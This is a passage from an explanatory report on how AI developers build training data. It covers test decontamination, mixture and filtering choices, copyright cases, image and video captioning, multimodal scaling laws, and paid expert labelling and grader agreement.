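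Developers also have to remove test questions from training data, because a model that has seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score. Reflection split each test item into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens and deleted any training document that contained at least 30 per cent of them. A 100-token question has 88 such sequences, so the threshold is 27 matches, which a single copied passage of 39 tokens would reach. This check misses paraphrased questions. For competitive programming problems, the team also compared meanings and asked a language model whether a training solution would solve the test problem with only mechanical changes.

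The last decision is how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula that predicts each test result from the mixture's proportions. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. This mixture contained much more science and software than the web does. It improved the predictions of 1-billion-parameter models on 41 of 54 tasks and worsened them slightly on 13.

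Mixtures also depend on what the model is for. Web pages make up 76 per cent of Dolma 3's final mix and code 7 per cent. The mix for Beam, which Reflection built for coding and agent work, is 40 per cent web pages and 35 per cent code. To reach that share of code, the team used its code 2.3 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for English web pages.

### What better corpora have contributed

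In 2026, Patel's team published an experiment that separates progress in data from progress in model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team took one published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a far larger crawl.

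The team trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and ran further tests with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so the team compared models by their average score on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. It then calculated how much more compute the 2019 version would have needed to reach the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and the newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

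Together, the 2025 recipe and corpus were about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, which is a factor of 1.57 a year over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so the savings in compute evidently overlap. Noise may account for some of the gap, since each of the 49 combinations was run only once. The team describes the two kinds of progress as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores.

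The team acknowledges other limits. The models were very small. A budget of 10^19 FLOP suits a model of roughly 300 million parameters and is a hundred-millionth of a 10^27 FLOP run. Many advances in model design matter mainly because they keep large runs stable, and small runs can't show that benefit. The benchmarks were easy and mostly tested English web prose. Models trained on the Pile, a varied corpus with patents, court opinions and scientific papers, scored much worse on them than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Most of the corpora were also selections from the same crawl, so the 12-fold gain comes largely from choosing better among existing pages. Developers can't repeat that indefinitely, and the experiment did not test synthetic data or work bought from experts.

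The result supports the view that data has driven much of the progress in pretraining, at least for small models. It also makes it harder to say whether data or compute matters more, because better data selection substitutes for compute. A small developer with a well-filtered corpus can match a rival that spends several times more on training.

### Why strict filtering can hurt large models

Patel's team suspects that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. A strict filter also leaves less text, so a large model must train on it more times. DCLM's standard selection keeps about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters would need between five and six passes over it to satisfy the Chinchilla rule, and each pass would help less than the one before.

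Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested training without a filter in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent. They trained models of different sizes on each until further training stopped helping. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample never gave results as good as four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave better results than all five. The team measured loss on clean text, including educational pages, so this advantage didn't come simply from preparing the models for junk text.

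Mohri and colleagues then added pages with their words in random order. After about 11 billion training tokens, equal to 16 passes over the original sample, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these additions than without them. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and by that stage this apparently helped the model more than another pass over the original sample.

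Developers still have reason to filter for now. From their small runs, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool would begin to beat training on a moderately filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. Even if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, going from a run of 10^27 FLOP to one of that size will take a little over four years.

At current budgets, the practical question is how strictly to filter, and studies disagree on whether to filter less as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of the corpus to keep rose from 3 per cent at 10^20 FLOP to 30 per cent at 10^23. The models saw each token only once, so repetition can't fully explain the rise. The share rose much more gradually when the team trained a fixed-size model for longer, as many developers do. *Removing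 Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for noise, and attributes the disagreement to the other study's reliance on extrapolation.

Reflection's results match those of the first study. The team ranked its English web text in 20 equal tiers. Its smallest models did best with the top three tiers and its largest test models with the top six. For Beam, which is larger still, the team kept nine and repeated the better ones up to about twice. With only three tiers, the same amount of training would have taken about 4.5 passes over the data instead of 1.5. The team had also shrunk the corpus for each small test model so that it repeated its data as often as Beam would. Otherwise the small models would have had plenty of fresh text, and strict filters would have looked better than they were. The evidence favours looser filters for larger models, but developers still have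 to test each corpus to find the right threshold.

### Keeping the text up to date

A model's built-in knowledge ends when its training corpus ends, and different parts of a corpus can end at different times. The web pages and academic PDFs in Dolma 3 run to December 2024, its mathematical pages to September 2024, its arXiv papers to April 2023 and its Wikipedia articles to March 2023. When Olmo 3, which was trained on Dolma 3, came out in late 2025, those Wikipedia articles were more than two and a half years old. When a fact changes, such as who holds an office, a corpus may also contain far more mentions of the old version than of the new one.

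New snapshots only partly fix this. Web text grows slowly, and much of each new crawl repeats earlier ones, so new crawls matter more for what they cover than for how much text they add. Deduplication helps a little. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled page in each group of near-duplicates, which should preserve the latest version of a page that someone has updated. But the crawl date only shows when a crawler visited the page, so an unchanged article from 2011 gets a new date with each visit. Deduplication also leaves in separate articles that contradict each other, because they are not near-duplicates.

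Adding new text to a model is harder than adding it to a corpus, because a finished model trained only on recent pages tends to lose some of what it learned earlier. Developers usually limit this loss by mixing in old data and making smaller adjustments to the weights. In the first stage of Beam's mid-training, 10 per cent of the data came from the pretraining corpus. The team also tested several peak learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment, and chose 5 per cent of the pretraining value as the best balance between learning and forgetting. The purpose was to add skills in science and coding, so this is only indirect evidence about keeping facts current.

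Reflection can add new data during pretraining with a method it calls tail-patching. The team prepares the full sequence of training data in advance. To add a source, it rebuilds only the part of the sequence that the model has not yet trained on. This avoids restarting the run, but it works only until the run ends. After that, an agent with web search can look up recent facts, which makes stale training data less of a problem.

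Newer snapshots also contain more pages written by language models. The pool that Mohri and colleagues used stops at the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, so it holds very little chatbot text. Classifiers may make this problem worse, because two of the collections that Ettinger and colleagues used as good examples consist of conversations with chatbots. A classifier trained on them probably favours pages that read like chatbot answers. Whether such text harms a model trained on it depends on how much of it there is and whether it replaces human writing or adds to it.

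### Permission to copy

Even good public text may be off limits. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, though compliance is voluntary. Ettinger and colleagues collected the academic PDFs with their own crawler, which identifies itself, follows these files and doesn't bypass paywalls. Sites can also refuse collection in their terms. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports that the publisher Ringier Axel Springer Polska bans automated collection for AI development without its written consent. A few such refusals remove little from an English corpus, but in a smaller language one large publisher may account for much of the professionally edited text.

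Developers can also pay for text. Several have signed licensing deals with news publishers, and Reflection used licensed textbooks and web pages from outside suppliers. How much developers need to buy depends largely on whether training counts as fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

American courts have ruled differently depending on the facts of the case. In June 2025, a federal judge found that Anthropic had not broken the law by training on copyrighted books but had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, this decision and another that month, in a case against Meta, were each limited to the evidence before the court. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the more than 482,000 books covered.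 A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

Assuming 130,000 tokens per book, that comes to 2.3 cents per token. At that rate, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would cost about $140 billion. But the payment was for taking pirated copies, so it is a poor guide to the price of a licence. Under the 2025 ruling, a developer that had obtained the same books lawfully might have owed their authors nothing further.

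An AI developer lost the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool with about 25,000 training memos, many of them based on summaries written by editors at the legal database Westlaw. Writing for the court in September, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use, because Ross had used the material for a highly similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. The tool only retrieved passages from court opinions and generated no text, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots.

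In a larger case that is still open, the New York Times and other publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government has sided with the developers on fair use. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If the publishers win, developers will have to license or drop text they have so far copied for little more than the cost of crawling it.

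## Matching images, video and audio to text

Public images, video and audio are plentiful, but most need work before a model can learn language from them. To learn what a picture shows, a model needs text that describes it, but the text beside a picture usually has another purpose. A recipe page may show a pie above the words "my grandmother's favourite", and the pie's alt text (the short description a web page stores for each image) may be only a file name. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes alt text as often noisy, ungrammatical or too brief. Speech in videos is no more reliable. A cook may talk about a holiday while whisking eggs, or name an ingredient ten seconds before picking it up.

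Cross-modal alignment is how closely the text, images, video and audio in a data item describe the same thing at the same moment. Developers improve it by discarding badly matched pairs, writing new captions, keeping images in their original place in documents, and cutting videos into short clips, each with its own text.

### Scoring image–caption pairs

A contrastive model can measure how well a caption fits an image. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the vectors of matching images and captions point in more similar directions, and those of mismatched pairs in less similar ones. Filtering a crawl with such a model takes four steps.

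1. A program extracts each image and its alt text, and drops broken images and empty texts.
2. The model computes a vector v for the image and a vector t for the text.
3. The program calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

s = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)

4. It keeps the pair only if s reaches a chosen threshold.

In 2022 the non-profit LAION used this method to build LAION-5B, a public set of 5.85 billion pairs, with a similarity threshold of 0.28 for English captions. DataComp, a 2023 benchmark, compares filters. Each team filters the same pool of pairs, trains a CLIP model on what is left, and tests it. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) used DataComp's "small" setting. A model trained on the unfiltered pool recognised only 2.5 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds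 of object. Training on a quarter of the pool, chosen for informative captions, gave higher accuracy but did not beat filtering by similarity.

Developers have to choose a threshold for each dataset because scores depend on the version of CLIP and the type of image. *SD-MAR* (2026) describes a small synthetic set of edited images, scored on a scale where 100 means perfect similarity. A threshold of 15 removed only 6 of its 6,001 pairs. The edited images and their prompts scored between 21.9 and 25.0 on average, so a typical pair would have failed LAION's test.

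A single score for how well a caption matches an image can also hide missing details. The caption "pie" fits a photo of a pie with three forks beside it, but leaves out the forks. *TuringViT* (2026) gives an example of a vague web caption that scored reasonably well because it named the right category. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) proposes replacing one phrase at a time and keeping pairs whose score changes. If "three forks" and "five forks" score the same, a model would probably learn little about counting from that pair.

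Filters can also discard good data. According to *BlendFusion* (2026), a low score may mean that the caption is wrong or that the image is hard to describe. An accurate caption of a rare loom may fail because CLIP's training data included few looms. The original CLIP was trained mainly on English text, so a correct Thai caption may fail too. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, describes a partial remedy in which the team grouped images by appearance and added data where images were sparse.

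### Writing new captions

Developers can also keep the image and replace the text, which is called recaptioning. The Qwen3-VL team gave each image and its original web text to a vision-language model, which reads images and text and writes text. The model had 32 billion parameters and was trained specifically to write captions. It described the objects, their attributes and their positions, and could take names from the web text that the image didn't reveal. The team then removed pairs whose new captions had nearly the same meaning. *TuringViT* adds a selection step, in which a model writes several captions for each image and a formula picks the one that best combines accuracy with detail.

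*HQ-CLIP* (2025) describes a set of 150 million recaptioned image-text pairs, with descriptions on average four times as long as the original captions. A CLIP model trained on this set scored 52.5 per cent on COCO and 77.9 per cent on Flickr, two tests of matching images with captions. A model trained on 2 billion filtered pairs scored 51.9 and 77.3 per cent. The recaptioned set thus gave slightly better results with less than a thirteenth as many pairs, but a large model had to process every image first.

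Captions that are better for one purpose can be worse for another. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2.3 billion parameters from scratch on plain text and different sets of captioned images. New captions improved answers to questions about images, while professional stock photographs improved the pictures the models generated. The new captions also differed more from ordinary web prose than the original captions did, and models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary text.

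Captioning models also invent details, such as a fourth fork hidden behind a pie. Similarity scores may miss these errors, because one false phrase in a long and otherwise accurate caption may hardly change the score. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that technical drawings full of repeated labels caused their captioning model to repeat text in loops and produce endless lists of numbers. Automated checks caught these captions and the team regenerated them, but the report acknowledges that factual errors can remain. Recaptioning also passes on the captioning model's weaknesses, so if it miscounts forks, the model trained on its captions learns from the wrong count.

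### Documents with pictures in place

An interleaved document keeps images in place among the text, so a photo of folded dough stays beside the instruction to fold it. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou built such documents from academic PDFs and other structured sources. A program converted the pages to plain text and inserted each image at its original position. It then removed garbled characters and poor images, and checked that the images and text were similar in meaning. The Qwen3-VL team also excluded advertisements and clickbait, and joined consecutive book pages into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, each with a required minimum proportion of images.

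Text interleaved with images resembles the prose that language models were trained on. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) found that earlier training on text carried over to interleaved documents but hardly at all to captions. A developer adding images to a finished language model therefore benefits more from its earlier training by using interleaved documents than by using isolated image-caption pairs.

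Duplicate images are harder to remove than duplicate text, because different pages can look alike. Xu and colleagues shrank images to 32 × 32 pixels, computed a short fingerprint of each and discarded matches. This worked for photographs but also discarded valid documents that shared a layout, so the team stopped using it for documents. The choice of permission rule mattered even more. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were in a reference database would have discarded about 96 per cent of MINT-1T, a large public set of interleaved documents in the team's corpus. The team instead removed only sites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2 per cent.

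### Cutting and time-stamping video

A video needs several kinds of text, each tied to a particular moment. A typical pipeline works as follows.

1. A program cuts the video into segments. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses fixed segments of 15 seconds, while *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes cutting at scene changes and picking key frames.
2. A speech recogniser transcribes what people say, and a text recogniser reads any words on the screen.
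3. A time label ties the frames to the clock. Qwen3-VL writes the time as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames.
4. A caption describes each segment, and the program joins frames and text in order.

Alibaba's previous model encoded time in the numbers that mark each token's position. In long videos these numbers became large and sparse, and the model needed training clips at many frame rates. Writing the times as text avoids both problems but uses some extra tokens.

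Timestamps are useful only if they are correct. If a program treats video at 29.97 frames a second as if it had exactly 30, the error is too small to notice in a short clip, but after an hour the timestamps are 3.6 seconds off, about a quarter of a 15-second segment. A transcript can then describe the previous action even though every word is right. Captions written from the frames avoid this problem, but they leave out whatever the speaker explained.

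Video also takes many more tokens than the text paired with it. In Apertus 1.5, a 512 × 512 pixel image takes 1,024 tokens and a minute of audio takes 2,400. At one such image per second, a minute of video would take about 61,000 tokens for the pictures, while a transcript of continuous speech over that minute would take only about 200.

Audio can be easier to match, because a transcript records the speaker's exact words. Xu and colleagues split recordings into consecutive clips and followed the sound of one clip with the transcript of the next. They made two versions of each sequence, with the alternation shifted by one clip, so that each clip appeared once as sound and once as text. The model had to continue a spoken passage in writing, which requires it to understand the words as well as transcribe them. To create examples of spoken requests, the team used a speech synthesiser to read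 out the user's side of about 640,000 written chats.

### What recent open models train on

The table shows how many tokens four recent open models trained on once their training included images or audio. It leaves out Apertus 1.5's final training on very long documents. The figures for MiMo-V2.6, a model family from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, come from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

| Model | Tokens with mixed media | Make-up |
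|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 4.0 trillion | 60% plain text, 32% images and their captions, 7% audio and its transcripts |
| Qwen3-VL | About 2.2 trillion | Plain text, captions, interleaved pages, documents, screen tasks and video |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 22 trillion, after 26 trillion of text alone | Images, screenshots and video; speech with text; captioned sounds |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 3 trillion, after 27 trillion of text alone | Same types as Flash |

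These totals are a poor guide to how much visual material a model has seen, because the number of tokens per image depends on the tokenizer, the program that turns images into tokens. Apertus 1.5 uses the Emu3.5 image tokenizer, which needs only a quarter as many tokens per image as its predecessor.

Some of these tokens had no matching text. Apertus 1.5 first learned to predict image and audio tokens on their own, then trained on matched pairs. A controlled study that Xu and colleagues summarise tested this order on a language model with 3 billion parameters. Adding about 57 billion tokens of uncaptioned images raised the model's score from 0.67 to 0.71 on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, and from 0.50 to 0.54 on GQA, a test of questions about photographs. The gains flattened as the image data grew, and the largest amounts damaged the model's knowledge and language skills. Unmatched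 media can therefore reduce the need for captions, but the model still needs matched pairs to learn how media relate to language.

### Scaling laws for mixed media

Media also compete with one another inside a model. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio on models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They extended the Chinchilla law to predict the loss for each medium m:

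L_m = E_m + A_m / [N × exp(c_m(1 − h_m))]^a_m + B_m / [U_m × φ_m × exp(Σ v_km h_k)]^b_m

The letters from the original law keep their meaning, but each medium has its own constants. h_m is the medium's share of the training tokens and U_m is its number of unique tokens. The other three terms are corrections:

- c_m measures how much the other media reduce the model capacity available to this one. For a medium with a tenth of the tokens, the effective number of parameters falls to 66 per cent of the total for text, 47 per cent for images and 19 per cent for audio.
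- φ_m is the value of all passes over the data, in fresh corpora. Four passes are worth 1.95 for images and 2.44 for audio, compared with the 3.7 that Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives for text.
- v_km measures how much another medium k helps or hinders learning, and the sum runs over all the other media. Adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens.

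These results may overstate the harm from repetition, because the team trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and overfit repeated data more than ordinary models do. Even so, under the law, repeating scarce media is often the best choice. The team's example is a model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of up to 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and 500 billion audio tokens. If all three media matter equally, the best plan repeats the images 2.6 times and the audio 5.3 times, and leaves about a third of the text unused. However, this example extrapolates far beyond the models the team trained.

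Captions may harm a model's performance on text more than images do. Tong and colleagues trained on 520 billion text tokens and a similar amount of other media. Adding raw video slightly improved the prediction of web text, while adding captioned images made it worse. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), removing the visual content from training examples barely changed the loss on plain text, and that content helped more on multimodal examples as compute grew. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* estimates that a model trained with 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens needs about 17 per cent more total compute to match a text-only model on text.

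Researchers disagree on whether vision needs more data than language. Tong and colleagues found that the best amount of visual data relative to text grows 14-fold as a model goes from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. Their exponents for mixture-of-experts models imply much smaller increases, about 5-fold and 10-fold. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, much as for text. Khandelwal and colleagues found the same for images. The results may differ because the models learn different tasks. Tong and colleagues measured how well their models generate images, which they do by gradually removing noise, whereas Shukor and colleagues' models only write text. The 51-fold figure is therefore a poor guide for a model that only needs to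 understand pictures.

### What models still fail to see

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 per cent and miscounted objects 23 per cent.

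The team built the questions from ones that earlier models had failed, so they exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. Images appear in 58 per cent of the questions, which partly explains why questions with images account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. But a question with an image was still about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one without. People got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, so the best models lack consistency more than ability. The study's strictest score counts a group of four related questions only if a model answers each one correctly four times. On visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 90.2 per cent of the groups and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62.4 per cent.

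Other tests are harder. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), published in July, the best of six models solved 9 of 85 tasks (10.6 per cent) that required scanning or tracing an image, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Newer models have appeared since, but *HumanSightBench* (2026), from November, still found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 questions that people find easy.

Gaps in the data are a plausible cause. People rarely write that two forks lie to the left of a plate, because the reader can see them, so a model learns little about position or number from even an accurate web caption. Few people describe where each button is on a screen, either. Developers have to make this data on purpose. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* describes labels that give the centre or outline box of each object, and the Qwen3-VL team added data on 3D positions and on how to operate software.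 Real examples of text in images are also scarce. About three-quarters of the text-recognition data in *LongCat-Next* is synthetic.

Adding other kinds of data can help a model more than adding examples of the task it is tested on, though. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed versions did better at answering questions about images. A shortage of labelled questions therefore matters less if a developer has enough varied general data.

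Architecture also matters, especially for fine detail. The Emu3.5 tokenizer represents each block of 16 × 16 pixels with one token, which blurs small print. Xu and colleagues think this is probably why Apertus 1.5 trails other open models at reading text in images. Better captions can't restore letters that the tokenizer has lost. How the model combines images with text seems to matter less. Shukor and colleagues compared models that process both together from the start with models that first pass images through a separate encoder, and the two types reached similar losses for the same compute.

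The effect of extra reasoning also suggests that models lose information early. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the model's strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. Thinking longer doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. The misreading could come from the image encoder or from the data that trained it, and none of these experiments varied both to see which causes miscounting. The evidence suggests that architecture causes errors with small print and, more tentatively, that data causes errors with position and number. Neither seems to impose a fixed limit, because the strict score on visual questions rose from 73.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

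## Human labelling and expert demonstrations

Developers buy human work mostly through data vendors. Some of it is simple enough for almost anyone, such as counting the forks beside a plate, and some needs a professional, such as judging a lawyer's advice on a lease. Models now do much of the simpler work. Reflection, for example, had a language model label its web pages, and Alibaba had one write its captions. Developers still pay people for what models can't do reliably, which is increasingly professional work.

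### What people produce

The table shows what a contractor might produce for one request, from a shopkeeper who wants to leave a lease two years early.

| Product | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | "Property law", or "this answer gives the wrong date" |
| Preference | Answer A is better than answer B |
| Worked solution | The memo a good lawyer would send, sometimes with the reasoning behind it |
| Rubric | "Finds the clause on early exit, 5 points"; "states the notice period, 3 points" |
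| Whole task | The request, the lease, the letters, the solution and the rubric |
| Recording | The lawyer's voice or screen during the work |

For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do such work. One slowed one-minute audio clips to a tenth of their normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped. Others wrote out every step of a chatbot's reasoning towards an ideal answer. Mercor, a large vendor, also hires teams to play the staff of an invented company. A team might produce a hundred or more documents, including emails, slides and forecasts, about a mining company considering a move into the data-centre business. A second team then uses these documents as the setting for tasks.

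Rubrics can also cover matters of taste. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive describes a poet writing a rubric for poems, much as an English professor would for essays. Developers can then use the rubric to score a model's attempts during training.

### From crowds to professionals

Early in the AI boom, vendors such as Scale AI hired people in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Thousands of people also wrote sample answers for chatbots and graded the chatbots' replies. By early 2025, Dzieza reports, developers worried that this method was reaching its limit. It had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. A grader without legal training can recognise fluent advice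 on a lease but would probably miss a misread clause.

Programming was the exception, because models could learn by trial and error from automatic tests. AI developers wanted similar tests for law, finance and medicine, and needed practitioners to write them.

Better models also raised the level of expertise required. Developers often want only tasks that their current model fails, which the trade calls "stumpers". A linguist told Dzieza that the model kept finding the right papers however obscure the question, so accepted rubrics had fallen from three or four a week to one by late 2025, after which the project ended.

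A weak job market has made recruiting easier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates among the workers, as well as people with full-time jobs. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. Demand was still strong in autumn 2026, when recruiters offered a civil rights attorney $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But crowd work hasn't disappeared, and in 2025 about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor.

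### One task from brief to acceptance

Vendors keep most of their procedures confidential. The steps below come from the interviews by Dzieza and by Barber and Denain, and from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2025), which describes how OpenAI built a test of professional work. Not every vendor follows all of these steps.

1. A developer finds that its model gives poor advice on commercial leases and orders a batch of tasks from a vendor.
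2. The vendor advertises for property lawyers. Applicants send a CV, answer questions on camera (often from an AI interviewer), and take a background check and a quiz.
3. A lawyer writes the shopkeeper's request, invents a lease and some letters, and drafts the ideal memo and a rubric. This takes several hours.
4. A second lawyer receives only the request and the documents, and writes a memo without seeing the first one. If one lawyer concludes that the shopkeeper owes $40,000 and the other that he owes nothing, either the lease is ambiguous or somebody has made a mistake.
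5. Reviewers check that the task fits the brief, resembles real work and includes everything a lawyer would need.
6. A current model attempts the task many times. If it always succeeds, the task is too easy. If it always fails, the second lawyer's solution at least shows that the task is possible.
7. The author corrects the faults, for example by adding a missing date or splitting a vague criterion in two. The reviewers then look again and accept the task or send it back.

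### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval is an unusually well-documented benchmark. It is not a training set, but developers hire the same sort of experts for both, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026).

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, counting only those in which at least 60 per cent of the work is digital. This gave 44 occupations, from nurses to property brokers. Each has 30 tasks, so the full set has 1,320.

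Experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. The experts based each task on their own real work, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Some tasks come with dozens of reference files.

OpenAI's models screened each draft for obvious problems, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work, but the experts writing the tasks could ignore this feedback. A generalist then checked the task against the project's requirements. Next, someone from the same occupation judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could complete it with the files provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Every task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. Most reviewers had started as task writers whose work stood out, and the best of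 them went on to train others.

Five reviews of each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks make 6,600 reviews. If each took 109 minutes, the average time an expert needed to assess a finished answer, the reviewing alone took about 12,000 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) use the same assumption to estimate, with low-to-medium confidence, wages of at least $566,000, excluding pay for writing the tasks. Their own model-written questions for 43 of the 44 occupations cost less than $1,000, but they concede that GDPval's data is better.

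### Agreement and correctness

The usual check on labels is to give two people the same items and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who nearly always choose the same label will agree often even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

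Suppose two lawyers mark 100 memos as sound or unsound and agree on 80. If each marks half of them sound, p_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

If each marks 90 of them sound, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

In the second case, each lawyer rejects 10 memos and they disagree about 20, so they never reject the same memo. These labels are useless to a developer trying to find bad advice, even though the agreement rate is still 80 per cent.

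Professionals often disagree when they grade work. For 220 of the GDPval tasks, experts compared unlabelled work by models and by people, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71 per cent. They did not calculate kappa because they considered it less suitable for ordered scores, although weighted versions exist for that purpose. Leaving ties aside, graders who tossed a coin would agree half the time, so 71 per cent corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.42. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the graders also weighed style, structure and appearance, on which good professionals differ.

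Agreement between graders is also weak evidence that they are right. Suppose one of two answers is better, each grader picks it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 0.71 gives q = 0.82, and a majority of three such graders would be right about 92 per cent of the time. But q = 0.18, which would mean each grader is usually wrong, gives the same agreement rate.

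Experts are usually right, but they can easily share a particular mistake. Two lawyers who learned a rule before the law changed will agree confidently on the wrong answer, and adding a third from the same generation won't help. Finding such an error takes evidence independent of their opinions, such as the current statute or a recalculated total. Expert fields are especially prone to this problem because few outsiders can spot the mistake.

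OpenAI's results give some idea of how often other experts disagree with a grader's verdict. When experts re-rated GPT-5 answers that had lost to a human's, they preferred the model's answer in 23 per cent of ratings. In about 29 per cent, they called the model's answer bad or catastrophic, with "catastrophic" meaning errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In most of the rest, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's.

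A model can replace some of this grading. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to compare answers as the experts did, and it agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on answers from OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. Human graders also agreed least on strong models, so both methods are weakest on the comparisons that matter most to frontier developers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not reliably assess them, for instance when they needed internet access. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a newer grader might do better.

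Kourabi and Patel found that, as of January 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, though a few companies were trying to automate this too.

### Managing the experts

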